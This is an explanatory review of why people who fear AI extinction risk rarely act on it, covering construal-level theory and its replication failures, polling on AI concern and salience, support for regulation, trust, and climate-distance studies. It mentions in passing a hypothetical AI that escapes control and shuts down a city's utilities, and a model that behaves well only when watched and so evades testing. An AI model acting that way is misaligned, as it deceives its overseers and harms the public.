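# Psychological Distance, Perceived Control and Indifference to AI Risk

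## What are psychological distance and perceived control?

Psychologists use psychological distance and perceived control to explain why people who call a danger serious often do nothing about it. Psychological distance is how far away something feels in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. Perceived control is people's belief that their own or their group's actions can change an outcome. People have less reason to act on a danger that feels distant or beyond their control. Researchers now apply both ideas to artificial intelligence (AI), including extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all people.

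Ruth, an invented but ordinary example, is 54 and keeps the accounts for a secondary school. She tells a pollster that AI could end humanity, and she means it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were also concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Yet Ruth has never signed a petition about AI, written to her representative about it or let it affect her vote. Most people would call her indifferent, but the word has several meanings, and whether they are right depends on which one they have in mind.

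### Five meanings of indifference

- A person may not know about the danger. She has never heard that advanced AI might kill people on a large scale, or she has heard the phrase and could not say how it might happen.
- She may know and not worry, either because she finds the argument weak or because she accepts it and feels nothing much.
- She may worry and still rank the issue low. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person thinks important. Someone can worry about thirty things at once, but only a few of them can sit near the top.
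- She may not support measures against the danger, such as a legal duty on companies to test new models before release. Policy support usually means agreement in a survey, which costs the respondent nothing.
- She may not act. Mobilisation means getting people to sign, write or protest, and that takes time and sometimes money or reputation.

Each item on the list doesn't necessarily depend on the one before it. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies, so at least 13% supported the standards without sharing the concern about human survival.

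Ruth knows about the risks of AI, worries about them and would support safety standards. But she ranks AI well below her pension and her mother's care, and she does not act. A film that made her more afraid would add to the worry she already has plenty of. The film might then look like a success to an experimenter who measured only her concern, but it would look like a failure to one who counted her letters to Congress.

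### Psychological distance and construal level

*Climate Change From a Distance* traces the idea that felt distance steers behaviour to Kurt Lewin, whose field theory explained what people do by the distances and forces they perceive between themselves and other people, events and goals. The best-known modern form of the idea is construal-level theory, developed by Yaacov Trope of New York University and Nira Liberman of Tel Aviv University. They began with time alone, in *Temporal Construal*. By 2010, in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, they treated time as one of four distances, alongside space, social distance and hypotheticality, which is the gap between what is real or likely and what is merely possible.

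All four distances are measured from the self, here and now. To think about a wedding next year, a flood in another country, a stranger's illness or a lottery win, people have to think beyond the here and now, and Trope and Liberman propose that they do this by thinking more abstractly. A construal is the way a person represents something in the mind, and construal level is how abstract or concrete that representation is. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a slice of pie, which a person can think of as homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust (a low, concrete level) or simply as dessert (a high, abstract one).

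Distance should push people up the scale because abstract ideas keep their meaning across more times and places. Soderberg and colleagues point out that "play a CD" is useless advice in a place or a decade without CDs, while "play some music" makes sense almost anywhere. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the shift with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and a couple's love for each other, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

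An AI disaster can be near or far on each of the four distances. Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and shuts down a city's electricity and water. In time, Ruth could expect this to happen next spring or in 2070, depending on her AI timeline (her belief about when AI of a given ability will arrive). In space, the city could be her own or one on another continent. Socially, the people queuing for water could be her colleagues and her mother, or strangers whose language she does not speak. In likelihood, she could put the odds at one in three or one in a million. If the disaster is near on every count, the theory predicts that she will think about which taps still run and whether her mother's stairlift has a battery. If it is far on every count, the theory predicts that she will think something like "we depend too much on technology" and go back to the accounts.

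Extinction risk from AI is unusual because an event that kills everyone would, by definition, reach Ruth's city and her family. Any objective distance it has must therefore be in time or likelihood, not in space or between people. But psychological distance depends on how an event feels, and Ruth may still picture extinction as something that happens to strangers near a laboratory in California. Reminding her that it would kill her too gives her no new information, but it may change how she pictures it.

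### Two predictions in opposite directions

Most people who use the theory in campaigns take one prediction from it, that distance should weaken emotion and therefore urgency, because people imagine distant dangers with fewer frightening details. This implies that campaigns should make the danger feel near.

*Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* proposes the construal-matching hypothesis, which holds that the degree to which distance or abstraction changes an emotion depends on whether the emotion rests on a concrete or an abstract judgement. Fear that the tap will run dry plausibly rests on a concrete judgement, while anger that a handful of companies are gambling with everyone's future plausibly rests on an abstract one and might persist despite considerable distance.

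Another prediction, about support for measures, points in the opposite direction. Trope and Liberman treat an option's desirability (the reason for wanting it) as a high-level feature and its feasibility (how easily one could get it) as a low-level feature. If distance makes people think abstractly, it should also make them give more weight to ends and less to practical obstacles. Soderberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Todorov, Goren and Trope in which participants rated their willingness to sign up for promotional campaigns that were either likely or unlikely to happen. As the campaigns became less likely, and so more distant, willingness rose for the attractive ones and fell for the convenient ones.

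From a distance, a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI models is about keeping people alive, a value nearly everyone holds, but up close it is about who inspects the data centres, whether every country signs and whether the school's software still works in September. Making the danger feel closer could therefore frighten Ruth more and also make her less supportive of the treaty. The theory could also predict either more or less action, since thinking concretely about *how* to write the letter may make it easier to write. So only half of construal-level theory supports the popular advice to bring a danger closer.

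### How well the theory has held up

Psychologists usually test the theory by asking people to imagine doing ordinary activities either tomorrow or next year, and then giving them the Behavior Identification Form. The form gives two descriptions of each action. For "locking a door", a respondent can choose "putting a key in the lock", which is concrete, or "securing the house", which is abstract. The score is the number of abstract choices.

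Soderberg and colleagues pooled 125 studies that measured abstraction by this form or by other means. They found that distance raised abstraction by an average of 0.475 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people normally differ on a scale. An effect of that size, respectable for social psychology, puts the average person in the "distant" group above roughly 68% of the "near" group. They also checked for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. A correction that filled in 39 presumably missing studies cut the effect to 0.299 SD. Soderberg and colleagues nonetheless stood by their estimate. They reasoned that unreliable measures would have lowered it while publication bias raised it, and that the two should offset each other to some extent, although nobody could know which was stronger.

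Alison Ledgerwood, a co-author of the meta-analysis, later became less confident in its estimate. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, she, Sánchez and Coleman judged that the 2015 figure was probably too high. The best-known results on the form came from small samples, with 32 people for time, 34 for similarity between people and 26 for likelihood. The one large study they listed, with 897 people, was unpublished and had found a small effect in the wrong direction. They ran a new study, with the analysis fixed in advance, in which students spent a minute imagining their lives one day or one year ahead. The 485 students they kept in the analysis chose the abstract description for an average of 13.88 of 25 actions when thinking a year ahead and 12.60 when thinking of tomorrow. The effect was real, but at 0.276 SD it was little more than half the 2015 estimate.

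Outsiders were harsher. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) concluded from a statistical analysis of the published results that they held no credible evidence for the theory, and offered this conclusion as a prediction for a large replication project then being planned. Calderon and colleagues also cite a 2024 reanalysis of the Soderberg data by Maier and colleagues, which estimated an effect near zero after applying a newer correction for publication bias. However, Replication Index, despite its hostility to the theory, has warned that this type of correction can pull real effects towards zero, so a near-zero estimate does not prove that there is no effect.

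Calderon and colleagues published the results of the replication project, the Construal Level International Multilab Replication (CLIMR), in April 2026. Seventy-eight laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people. Each person took part in one of four experiments, one for each distance. A positive number in the table means that people thought more abstractly about distant things, as the theory predicts.

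| Distance | People | Original effect (SD) | CLIMR effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2,941 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 2,973 | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Between people | 2,926 | new design | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | 2,936 | new design | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

The effect of distance in time is a third of one answer on a 19-item form. An experiment would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but the median earlier study had 70. The result for distance between people was backward because the abstract descriptions on the form sound nicer than the concrete ones, and people describe their friends kindly. Once Calderon and colleagues allowed for this, the effect shrank to 0.006.

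Calderon and colleagues had checked whether the experiment could have failed to make anything feel distant, or the form could have failed to pick up abstraction. Participants who rated the instructions felt large differences in distance, from 0.98 SD for time to 1.98 SD for likelihood. In earlier tests, scores on the same form shifted by 1.42 SD when the researchers explicitly told people to think abstractly.

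In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, defenders of the theory object that many participants were inattentive or were not reading in their first language, that some translations lost the meaning of the originals, and that the manipulations were weak or confusing. They also reanalyse part of the data and report a new study, and both show an effect of time. Some of these objections are hard to reconcile with the results. When Calderon and colleagues dropped everyone who had failed a comprehension question, the time effect stayed at 0.08. Results also differed between laboratories and languages no more than would be expected by chance, whereas bad translations in a few countries would have produced larger differences. The objection to the distance ratings is stronger, since participants rated instructions from an experiment they had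 not taken part in. Calderon and colleagues also concede that the form measures only one side of abstraction, the contrast between why and how.

Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, argues for revising theories as evidence accumulates instead of simply accepting or rejecting them. But little evidence remains to support a revised construal level theory. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reran 20 randomly chosen published construal-level studies with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate. Of the four distances, time has the most support, with an effect on abstraction somewhere between very small and modest. CLIMR found almost no evidence of an effect for the other three.

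CLIMR is only limited evidence against the idea that people neglect AI risk because it feels far away. It tested only the link from distance to abstract thinking, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately left aside the effects on judgement and behaviour. People may care less about distant dangers for reasons unrelated to abstraction, such as discounting later losses, caring more about their own families than about strangers, and dismissing harms they think improbable. CLIMR does weaken the assumption that the four distances are interchangeable, and the argument that distance builds support by directing people's attention to values. Each distance therefore needs its own test. *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences* (2025) found that, among 700 Republicans, disasters striking their own group mattered for climate attitudes, while distance in time, space and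 likelihood generally did not.

### Perceived control, efficacy and fatalism

Suppose dangerous AI doesn't feel distant to Ruth, and she expects it within five years and in her own city. She could still do nothing because she sees nothing worth doing. Perceived control has several parts, and she can lack any one of them while having the rest.

Self-efficacy is the belief that one can take a given action. To write to her representative about AI, Ruth would have to know who that is, work out what to say and trust herself not to sound foolish on a subject she associates with engineers. The belief is specific to each action, so she may feel able to sign a petition but not to speak at a public meeting.

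Response efficacy is the belief that the action or policy, if carried out, would reduce the danger. Ruth may be happy to sign a petition for compulsory testing of new models but doubt that testing would catch a model that behaves well only while people are watching. Building her confidence in herself would not remove this doubt, because it is about the testing.

Collective efficacy is the belief that people acting together can bring about a change, for instance that a few million single-issue voters could make governments stop the riskiest training runs. Ruth might firmly believe this and still stay home because she thinks a movement of millions will succeed or fail regardless of whether she joins. This is the free-rider problem, and optimism about the movement, if anything, makes it worse.

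Political efficacy is the belief that one can influence government and that government responds. A person can easily hold one of these beliefs without the other. Ruth may think she is capable of making a case to Congress but that Congress listens to the AI companies instead.

Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. A common example about AI is "If our companies stop, somebody else will build it and it will kill us anyway." Fatalism is a much stronger belief than personal powerlessness. Ruth can be sure that *she* has no influence while thinking that two governments, or five chief executives, could end the danger. She then has little perceived control but is not a fatalist. Fatalism can also be optimistic. A man who is certain that AI will turn out well regardless has as little reason to act as one who is certain of doom. Believing that someone will build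 advanced AI sooner or later is not fatalism about harm, as long as the person thinks safety measures can still change what happens next.

When Ruth tells an interviewer "there's nothing I can do about AI", she may mean that she wouldn't know how to act, that the proposed laws wouldn't work, that nobody will join her, that politicians don't listen, or that the outcome is already settled. A template letter addresses only the first of these. The parts of control also affect different kinds of indifference. Ruth needs some response efficacy to agree in a survey that companies should test their models, but hardly any self-efficacy, because saying yes is easy. To act, she needs nearly all the parts of control. Psychologists who study health warnings add that a frightened person who feels powerless may get rid of the fear instead of the danger.

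### Two hypotheses about indifference to AI risk

The distance hypothesis is that people who accept that AI could do catastrophic harm stay passive because the harm feels far away. If it is right, a message that makes the danger feel nearer should raise concern, and then salience, policy support and action. The evidence seems stronger for the early steps than for the later ones. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system of language models that helps people write stories about their own lives after a policy failure, such as a 14-month wait for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. They tested it on science funding with 1,007 people and on satellite cybersecurity with 894. Compared with an expert-written story, it made the risk feel closer by 0.36 SD on science funding and 0.38 SD on satellites. Support for the matching policies rose by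 0.16 SD and 0.54 SD respectively. The two studies measured support with different questions, so the comparison is loose, but similar gains in closeness did not produce similar gains in support. On climate change, *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* reports little evidence that reducing distance on its own gets people to act.

The control hypothesis is that people stay passive because they do not believe that anything they or their group could do would change the outcome. If it is right, frightening Ruth further will achieve little, but showing her a step she can take, with reasons to think it works, should make her more likely to act even if she becomes no more concerned. The two hypotheses are compatible, since one person may feel far from the danger, another may feel powerless against it, and Ruth may feel both. The cleanest way to separate them is an experiment in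 which some people read that the danger is close, some read that action works, some read both and some read neither. If reading that the danger is close leads people to act only when they also read that action works, then distance was at most part of the problem.

Surveys alone cannot show whether feeling close to the danger of AI and able to affect it leads people to act. People who have campaigned on AI probably do feel this way more than others, but they may feel so because they campaigned. An experimenter has to change the belief first and then see what people do.

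## How indifferent is the public to AI risk, and how powerless does it feel?

By autumn 2026, most Americans said they were concerned about AI and wanted stricter rules for it, but hardly any mentioned it when pollsters asked for the country's most important problem. Of the five kinds of indifference, only low salience stands out in the polls. Distrust of the governments and companies in charge of AI is also widespread, though it is only one part of feeling powerless.

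### Awareness

Asking people directly whether AI could cause human extinction suggests the connection to them. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of such risks, instead asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts those who write AI, robots or computers. Otto, reporting for the Observatory, puts the share at 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round. With samples of 300, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is very unlikely to be. Otto calls the method rough, partly because some participants clearly did not take the questions seriously.

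Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults nearly the same question in the summer of 2024 and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. Climate change came first with 58%, then nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42% and pandemics with 37%. Asteroids and other cosmic events, at 25%, also came well ahead of AI.

In 2023 the polling company YouGov had asked British people to choose up to three causes from a list, and about 17% chose AI. That was nearly twice AI's score in Rethink's survey, where people wrote their answers in blank spaces. Climate change, pandemics and asteroids all scored lower on YouGov's list than in Rethink's survey, probably because most people ticked two causes on the list but wrote down three in the blanks. Rethink suggests two reasons for AI's higher score on the list. People may not think of AI until they see it listed,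 and then find it plausible, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. Only the first group is indifferent because they don't know, and the survey can't show how large each group is.

### Worry

In the Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September 2026, 73% of American adults were concerned about human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 25% had little or no concern. This looks like a complete reversal from April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT. Rethink Priorities estimated that month, from a sample of 2,444, that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI, 21% worried a fair amount and fewer than 10% worried a lot.

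Those 2023 figures are now out of date, but they don't contradict Quinnipiac's. Rethink asked how much people worried *in their daily lives* about AI's negative effects. Ruth could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned about human survival and, on the same afternoon, tell Rethink that she worries about AI only a little, because invoices and her mother's appointments fill her day.

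YouGov had recently asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink pointed out that people could call themselves concerned because they thought the event likely, because it would be terrible if it happened, or because they felt anxious, and it chose its own wording to avoid this ambiguity. Quinnipiac's 73% is ambiguous in the same way, and some of those people probably meant little more than that human extinction would be bad. The 38% who were very concerned are a safer guide to how many people feel strongly, though even they may not worry about it daily.

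Asking the same question repeatedly is the best way to measure how much worry has grown, and polls that do this show less change than the comparison with 2023 would suggest. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reported that the share of British adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. In the United States, 53% told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The number of people who named AI as a possible cause of extinction in the Observatory's surveys more than tripled between the first and latest rounds. The idea that AI could cause extinction therefore seems to have spread much faster than general attitudes to AI have worsened, although the British and American figures come from different questions and can't be compared directly.

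People also worry about many AI risks besides extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, a report by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights on a December 2025 survey of British adults, compared how much people feared each outcome with how likely they thought it was. Lost privacy and the replacement of low-paid jobs scored high on both. People also feared biological weapons and threats to nuclear control, but thought them less likely. This is psychological distance in likelihood, and it fits the distance hypothesis, at least as a description, but it doesn't show that people would act on these dangers if they seemed more likely.

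### Why polls on the same subject disagree

Several American pollsters asked about AI in early 2023. Rethink repeated some of YouGov's and Monmouth University's questions, with changes, and compared the results.

| Opinion | Earlier poll | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 44% (YouGov, no time limit) | 22% within 50 years, 9% within 10 |
| AI will do more good than harm | 9% (Monmouth) | 48% |
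| Support for a pause on some AI research | 58% to 61% (YouGov) | 51% |
| A federal agency should regulate AI | 55% (Monmouth) | 70% |

The gap on extinction comes at least partly from the time limit in Rethink's question. YouGov set none, so its respondents could have been thinking of extinction centuries away. The answer scales also differed. YouGov's 44% combines "very likely" and "somewhat likely" answers, while Rethink counted everyone who answered "moderately likely" or higher.

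In Monmouth's poll, 46% expected AI to do equal amounts of good and harm, compared with only 19% in Rethink's, perhaps because Rethink offered more grades of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way could choose an answer that reflected this. Monmouth had also described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people think of robots in films.

Rethink suspected that YouGov had raised support for a pause by mentioning that over 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter asking for one. When Rethink wrote "some" leaders instead and added that other technology leaders disagreed, support fell by 7 to 10 points. But one of YouGov's three versions also included a short statement of opposition and still got 60% support, so the opposing view alone can't explain the drop.

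The last row shows that wording does not explain every difference between polls. Monmouth and Rethink both asked, in almost the same words, about an agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and their results differed by 15 points. The gap must come from the three months between the polls, who took part, or what people had read earlier in the questionnaire.

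Poll results depend on the answer options as well as the question. In 2023, 51% of Rethink's respondents supported a pause. In 2026, Quinnipiac offered four views on what American AI companies should do, and 30% of respondents said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The 21-point difference is weak evidence that support for a halt fell, because Quinnipiac offered an option between a pause and carrying on, and Rethink did not. Another 47% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down, and many of them would presumably have backed a pause if they could only say yes or no to it.

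Claims about trends have the same problem. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote that concern about losing control of AI was holding steady at around 60% of people. They cited a 2023 British government survey and a 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of five countries. Surveys of different populations cannot show that concern held steady, because it could have fallen in Britain and been higher in Poland, and the totals would still match. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which concern about AI's harms declined. But the 2023 comparisons show that a change in wording or answer options can by itself produce a gap of about 20 or 30 points between two polls. Neither stable concern nor a steep fall means much unless both polls used the same question and sampled the same population.

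### Where AI ranks

Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer without a list of options and can name more than one problem. In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone. Government and poor leadership came first with 28%, followed by immigration with 12%, and the economy in general and the cost of living with 11% each. AI has no category of its own. The closest one, "advancement of computers/technology", got less than 0.5%, and it had not risen above 1% in any month since January.

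But climate change scored no better despite decades of campaigns. The whole category of environment, pollution and climate change got 1% in July. People name whatever is in the news or hurting their finances that month. The question may also undercount concern about AI, because someone who answers "AI is taking our jobs" could be counted under unemployment.

Pollsters get a much higher figure when they put AI on a list and let people choose freely. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported a survey of 1,119 adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) from 8 to 12 October. AI was among the most important issues for their vote for 35% of respondents, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war in Iran.

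| What pollsters asked Americans in 2026 | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 73% |
| Which issues are among the most important for your vote? | AP-NORC in EconoTimes, October | 35% for AI |
| What is the country's most important problem? | Gallup, July | under 0.5% for computers and technology |

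Ruth could be among the people in the first row but not the other two without changing her mind. With each question, she has to weigh AI against more of the other things in her life, and for the last one she has to think of it without being prompted.

On election day, 3 November 2026, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) placed health care and the Iran war alongside the economy at the top.

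Other countries look similar. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked the use of AI as less of a problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment in the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In the British survey of December 2025, 29% named the cost of living, 23% immigration, 17% the National Health Service and 11% jobs, while a low single-digit percentage named AI. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), a study of 107 countries, found that the top national concerns were the economy, work, governance and safety.

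*What the UK public thinks about AI* argues that such rankings are misleading, since AI already affects people through the issues they do name. Its focus groups talked about software that sets insurance prices and rejects job applications before a person has seen them. The argument works well for jobs, prices and public services but badly for extinction, because people would not count losing control of AI under any everyday issue. If anything, it suggests that extinction is even less salient than the rankings imply, since some of the 35% who named AI as a voting issue must have been thinking of jobs or data centres. In a Gallup survey that EconoTimes also cites, 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction as extremely important to their vote for Congress.

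Low salience alone does not support either the distance hypothesis or the control hypothesis. People can prioritize only a few issues, and in 2026 Americans had a war and high prices to think about. A voter could feel that AI was both close and controllable and still rank grocery prices above it.

### Support for safety measures

The public is hardly indifferent to AI policy. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents backed independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% were against. Setting guardrails for AI in the United States was important to 91%, and 74% of all respondents called it "very important". A combined 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down.

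Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported in early October on an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said about right and 8% said too slowly. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, but most people in both parties wanted it kept under human control.

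Poll respondents can agree to independent standards without hearing which body would set them or what they would cost, and people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. The British researchers tried to avoid this tendency to agree by making people choose between two defensible positions. Asked whether to trust leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily or to let the government investigate, audit and halt risky systems, 78% chose government powers and 10% chose the companies. People split almost evenly on whether the health service should share anonymised patient data with researchers and companies, so they were not picking the cautious side by reflex, and British support for oversight looks genuine.

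These answers don't show whether people have acted on their views. According to the British report, people who favour regulation are more likely to vote and to be politically active, but this refers to politics in general, and they may never have done anything about AI.

### What people think they can control

Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told reporters covering the AP-NORC poll that his main worry about AI was losing his job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," adding that AI was "going to evolve". He might mean that he personally has no influence, or that nobody has. The polls leave the same ambiguity, because most of them measure something close to perceived control rather than perceived control itself.

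The King's College London survey of 2,055 British adults in June 2026 came closest to asking about personal control. In it, 70% said it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to, but 42% said they deliberately limited their use of it, mostly because of privacy and security concerns. People can evidently feel unable to escape AI and still control how much they use it. Both answers concern AI in people's own lives, not their influence over its development. Someone could avoid AI altogether and have no influence over whether a company trains a dangerous system, or use it every day and still lead a campaign against it.

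Confidence in government, which bears on political efficacy, is much weaker than support for regulation. In the British survey, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, including 48% who trusted it "not at all", and only 18% trusted it to any degree. *What the UK public thinks about AI* compares this with a 2025 figure of 59% for distrust of government in general. In the United States, few people in the AP-NORC poll thought that either party handled AI better than the other, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

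Yet 85% of the same British respondents wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. Since 80% distrusted the government that would have to enforce those laws, at least 65% must have held both views. Doubting the government therefore did not make most of those who doubted it give up on regulation.

Several focus-group members thought that the government could regulate AI if it chose to, but that AI companies had captured it. Rory, who works in the health service, complained that the industry had written the governing party's position on AI. Chioma, a policy researcher, said that people had to demand a government capable of making rules, and that giving up on rules because of a bad government "would be surrender". These people seem to have response efficacy but little political efficacy, since they think rules would work but doubt that government will write them. The focus groups were too small to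 show how common this combination is.

None of these polls measured fatalism. Someone who doesn't trust the government to control AI may still have great faith in engineers, courts or a treaty. To measure fatalism, pollsters would have to ask whether the outcome depends on what people do, with separate questions about the respondent, voters acting together, companies and governments. Without such questions, nobody knows whether 5% or 40% of the public is fatalistic about AI.

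### Do beliefs about control go with support for regulation?

Two studies have compared people's views on regulating AI with their views on whether it can be controlled or predicted. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reanalysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. About 70% agreed, at least somewhat, that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, and 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. Respondents also said whether the rules the European Union was then planning in its AI Act were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough, though only 23% had heard of them.

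Cremaschi and colleagues used the survey answers to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of questions connected by arrows. An arrow from one question to another means that the first answer helps predict the second, even when the answers to any other questions with arrows into the second are known. They then calculated how much of the variation in one answer each of the others could account for. These shares overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%.

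Fear of uncontrollable AI accounted for 87.7% of the variation in whether people thought the EU rules were not strict enough. Of those who strongly agreed that they had this fear, 48% thought so, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. But this fear accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in whether people wanted legal requirements at all.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. In the network, fear is linked to support for legal requirements mainly through people's view of the EU rules, and that view makes little difference to support. Legal requirements had the support of 93% of those who found the rules too weak, 92% of those who found them appropriate, and even 73% of those who found them too strict. Support calculated from the published probabilities is roughly 91% among the most fearful and 88% among the least fearful. Since 90% of all respondents in Germany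 in 2023 wanted legal requirements, fear could add very little to support, but it mattered for how strict people wanted the rules to be.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this ceiling by asking people to choose between regulations. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied randomly in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the difference made by either of the other two features.

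This preference for safety was stronger among people who found AI's effects on society unpredictable, saw AI as risky, or expected it to affect them personally. Expecting to be affected personally resembles low psychological distance, so this study bears slightly on both hypotheses. Left-right ideology made no clear difference. In a separate analysis of whether AI needs regulation at all, neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms was significantly associated with support for regulation. This matches the British findings, in which the two groups most likely to want stronger laws (96% and 94%) also trusted the government least, with only 3% of one and 10% of the other trusting it to control AI.

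Neither study can show that making people see AI as uncontrollable or unpredictable would make them support regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals, so they can say that putting safety first *causes* people to choose a proposal more often, but they could not randomise who found AI unpredictable. People who find it unpredictable may also read more news, dislike their employer's new software or worry more about everything, and any of these could explain both their view of AI and their support for regulation.

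The arrows in the German study are no better as evidence of cause. Before running the analysis, Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some directions, such as any arrow from a view about AI to a person's politics. The computer chose the rest to fit the answers, which each person gave in a single phone call. The same data are just as striking when read in the other direction. Among people who thought the EU rules too weak, 60% strongly feared uncontrollable AI, compared with 29% of those who thought the rules appropriate. Their fear may have made them want stricter rules, or hearing that the rules were weak may have made them afraid.

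Agreement that "AI will become uncontrollable" is also a poor measure of perceived control. The statement is a prediction about machines, while perceived control is a belief about what people can do. One respondent may fear uncontrollable AI because she thinks governments could prevent it but are failing to. A fatalist would agree with the same statement but see no point in any law. A survey that records only their agreement does not distinguish between them.

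## Did making climate change feel closer increase support for action?

In studies that made climate change feel closer, belief tended to rise slightly, support for climate policy rose inconsistently, and effort rose little or not at all. Researchers have tested the distance hypothesis more on climate change than on any other danger, so these results are the best guide to what might happen if campaigners made AI risk feel closer. The guide is imperfect because people have lived through floods and heatwaves but not an AI catastrophe.

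### Closeness and concern in a British survey

Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, measured all four distances in one survey. The polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed 1,822 people aged 15 and over across Great Britain in early 2010. For space, respondents said whether climate change would mostly affect faraway areas and whether it would affect their own. For social distance, they said whether it would have a big impact on people like them and whether it would mostly affect developing countries. For time, they said when Britain would start to feel the effects. For likelihood, Spence and colleagues combined answers about whether climate change was really happening, whether humans caused it, whether scientists agreed and whether people exaggerated it.

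Even in 2010, many respondents did not see climate change as distant. About 41% said Britain was already feeling the effects, and very few thought the effects were more than 50 years away or would never come. About 53% expected climate change to affect their local area, while 30% did not. Answers on social distance were mixed. About 45% expected a big impact on people like themselves, and 46% thought climate change would mostly affect developing countries.

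People were more concerned about climate change if they expected it to affect their area and people like them, expected it soon, and had few doubts about it. Together, the distance questions accounted for about 54% of the variation in concern, which is a lot for a survey. But the likelihood scale, which measured doubts, inflates this figure. Someone who thinks climate change is exaggerated is bound to be less concerned about it, so the questions about doubt and concern partly measure the same thing. Spence and colleagues acknowledge that their distance scale and their measure of concern may overlap.

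People who felt closer to climate change were also more prepared to use less energy to help tackle it. Concern accounted for about three quarters of this association, and among equally worried people, closeness made only a small difference.

However, people who thought developing countries would suffer most were *more* prepared to save energy, although they were no more concerned. Perhaps they wanted to spare people who had done little to cause the problem. *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change* (Brügger, Dessai and colleagues, 2015) later summarised the survey as finding that people who saw climate change as a distant threat were more motivated to act. That overstates the result, which came from a single question about developing countries, while the combined distance scale showed the opposite.

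Ipsos MORI interviewed each person once, so the survey can't show whether feeling that climate change was close made people concerned, or being concerned made it feel close. The survey also measured what people said they were prepared to do, and saying they would act is easier than acting.

### Experiments that moved the threat nearer

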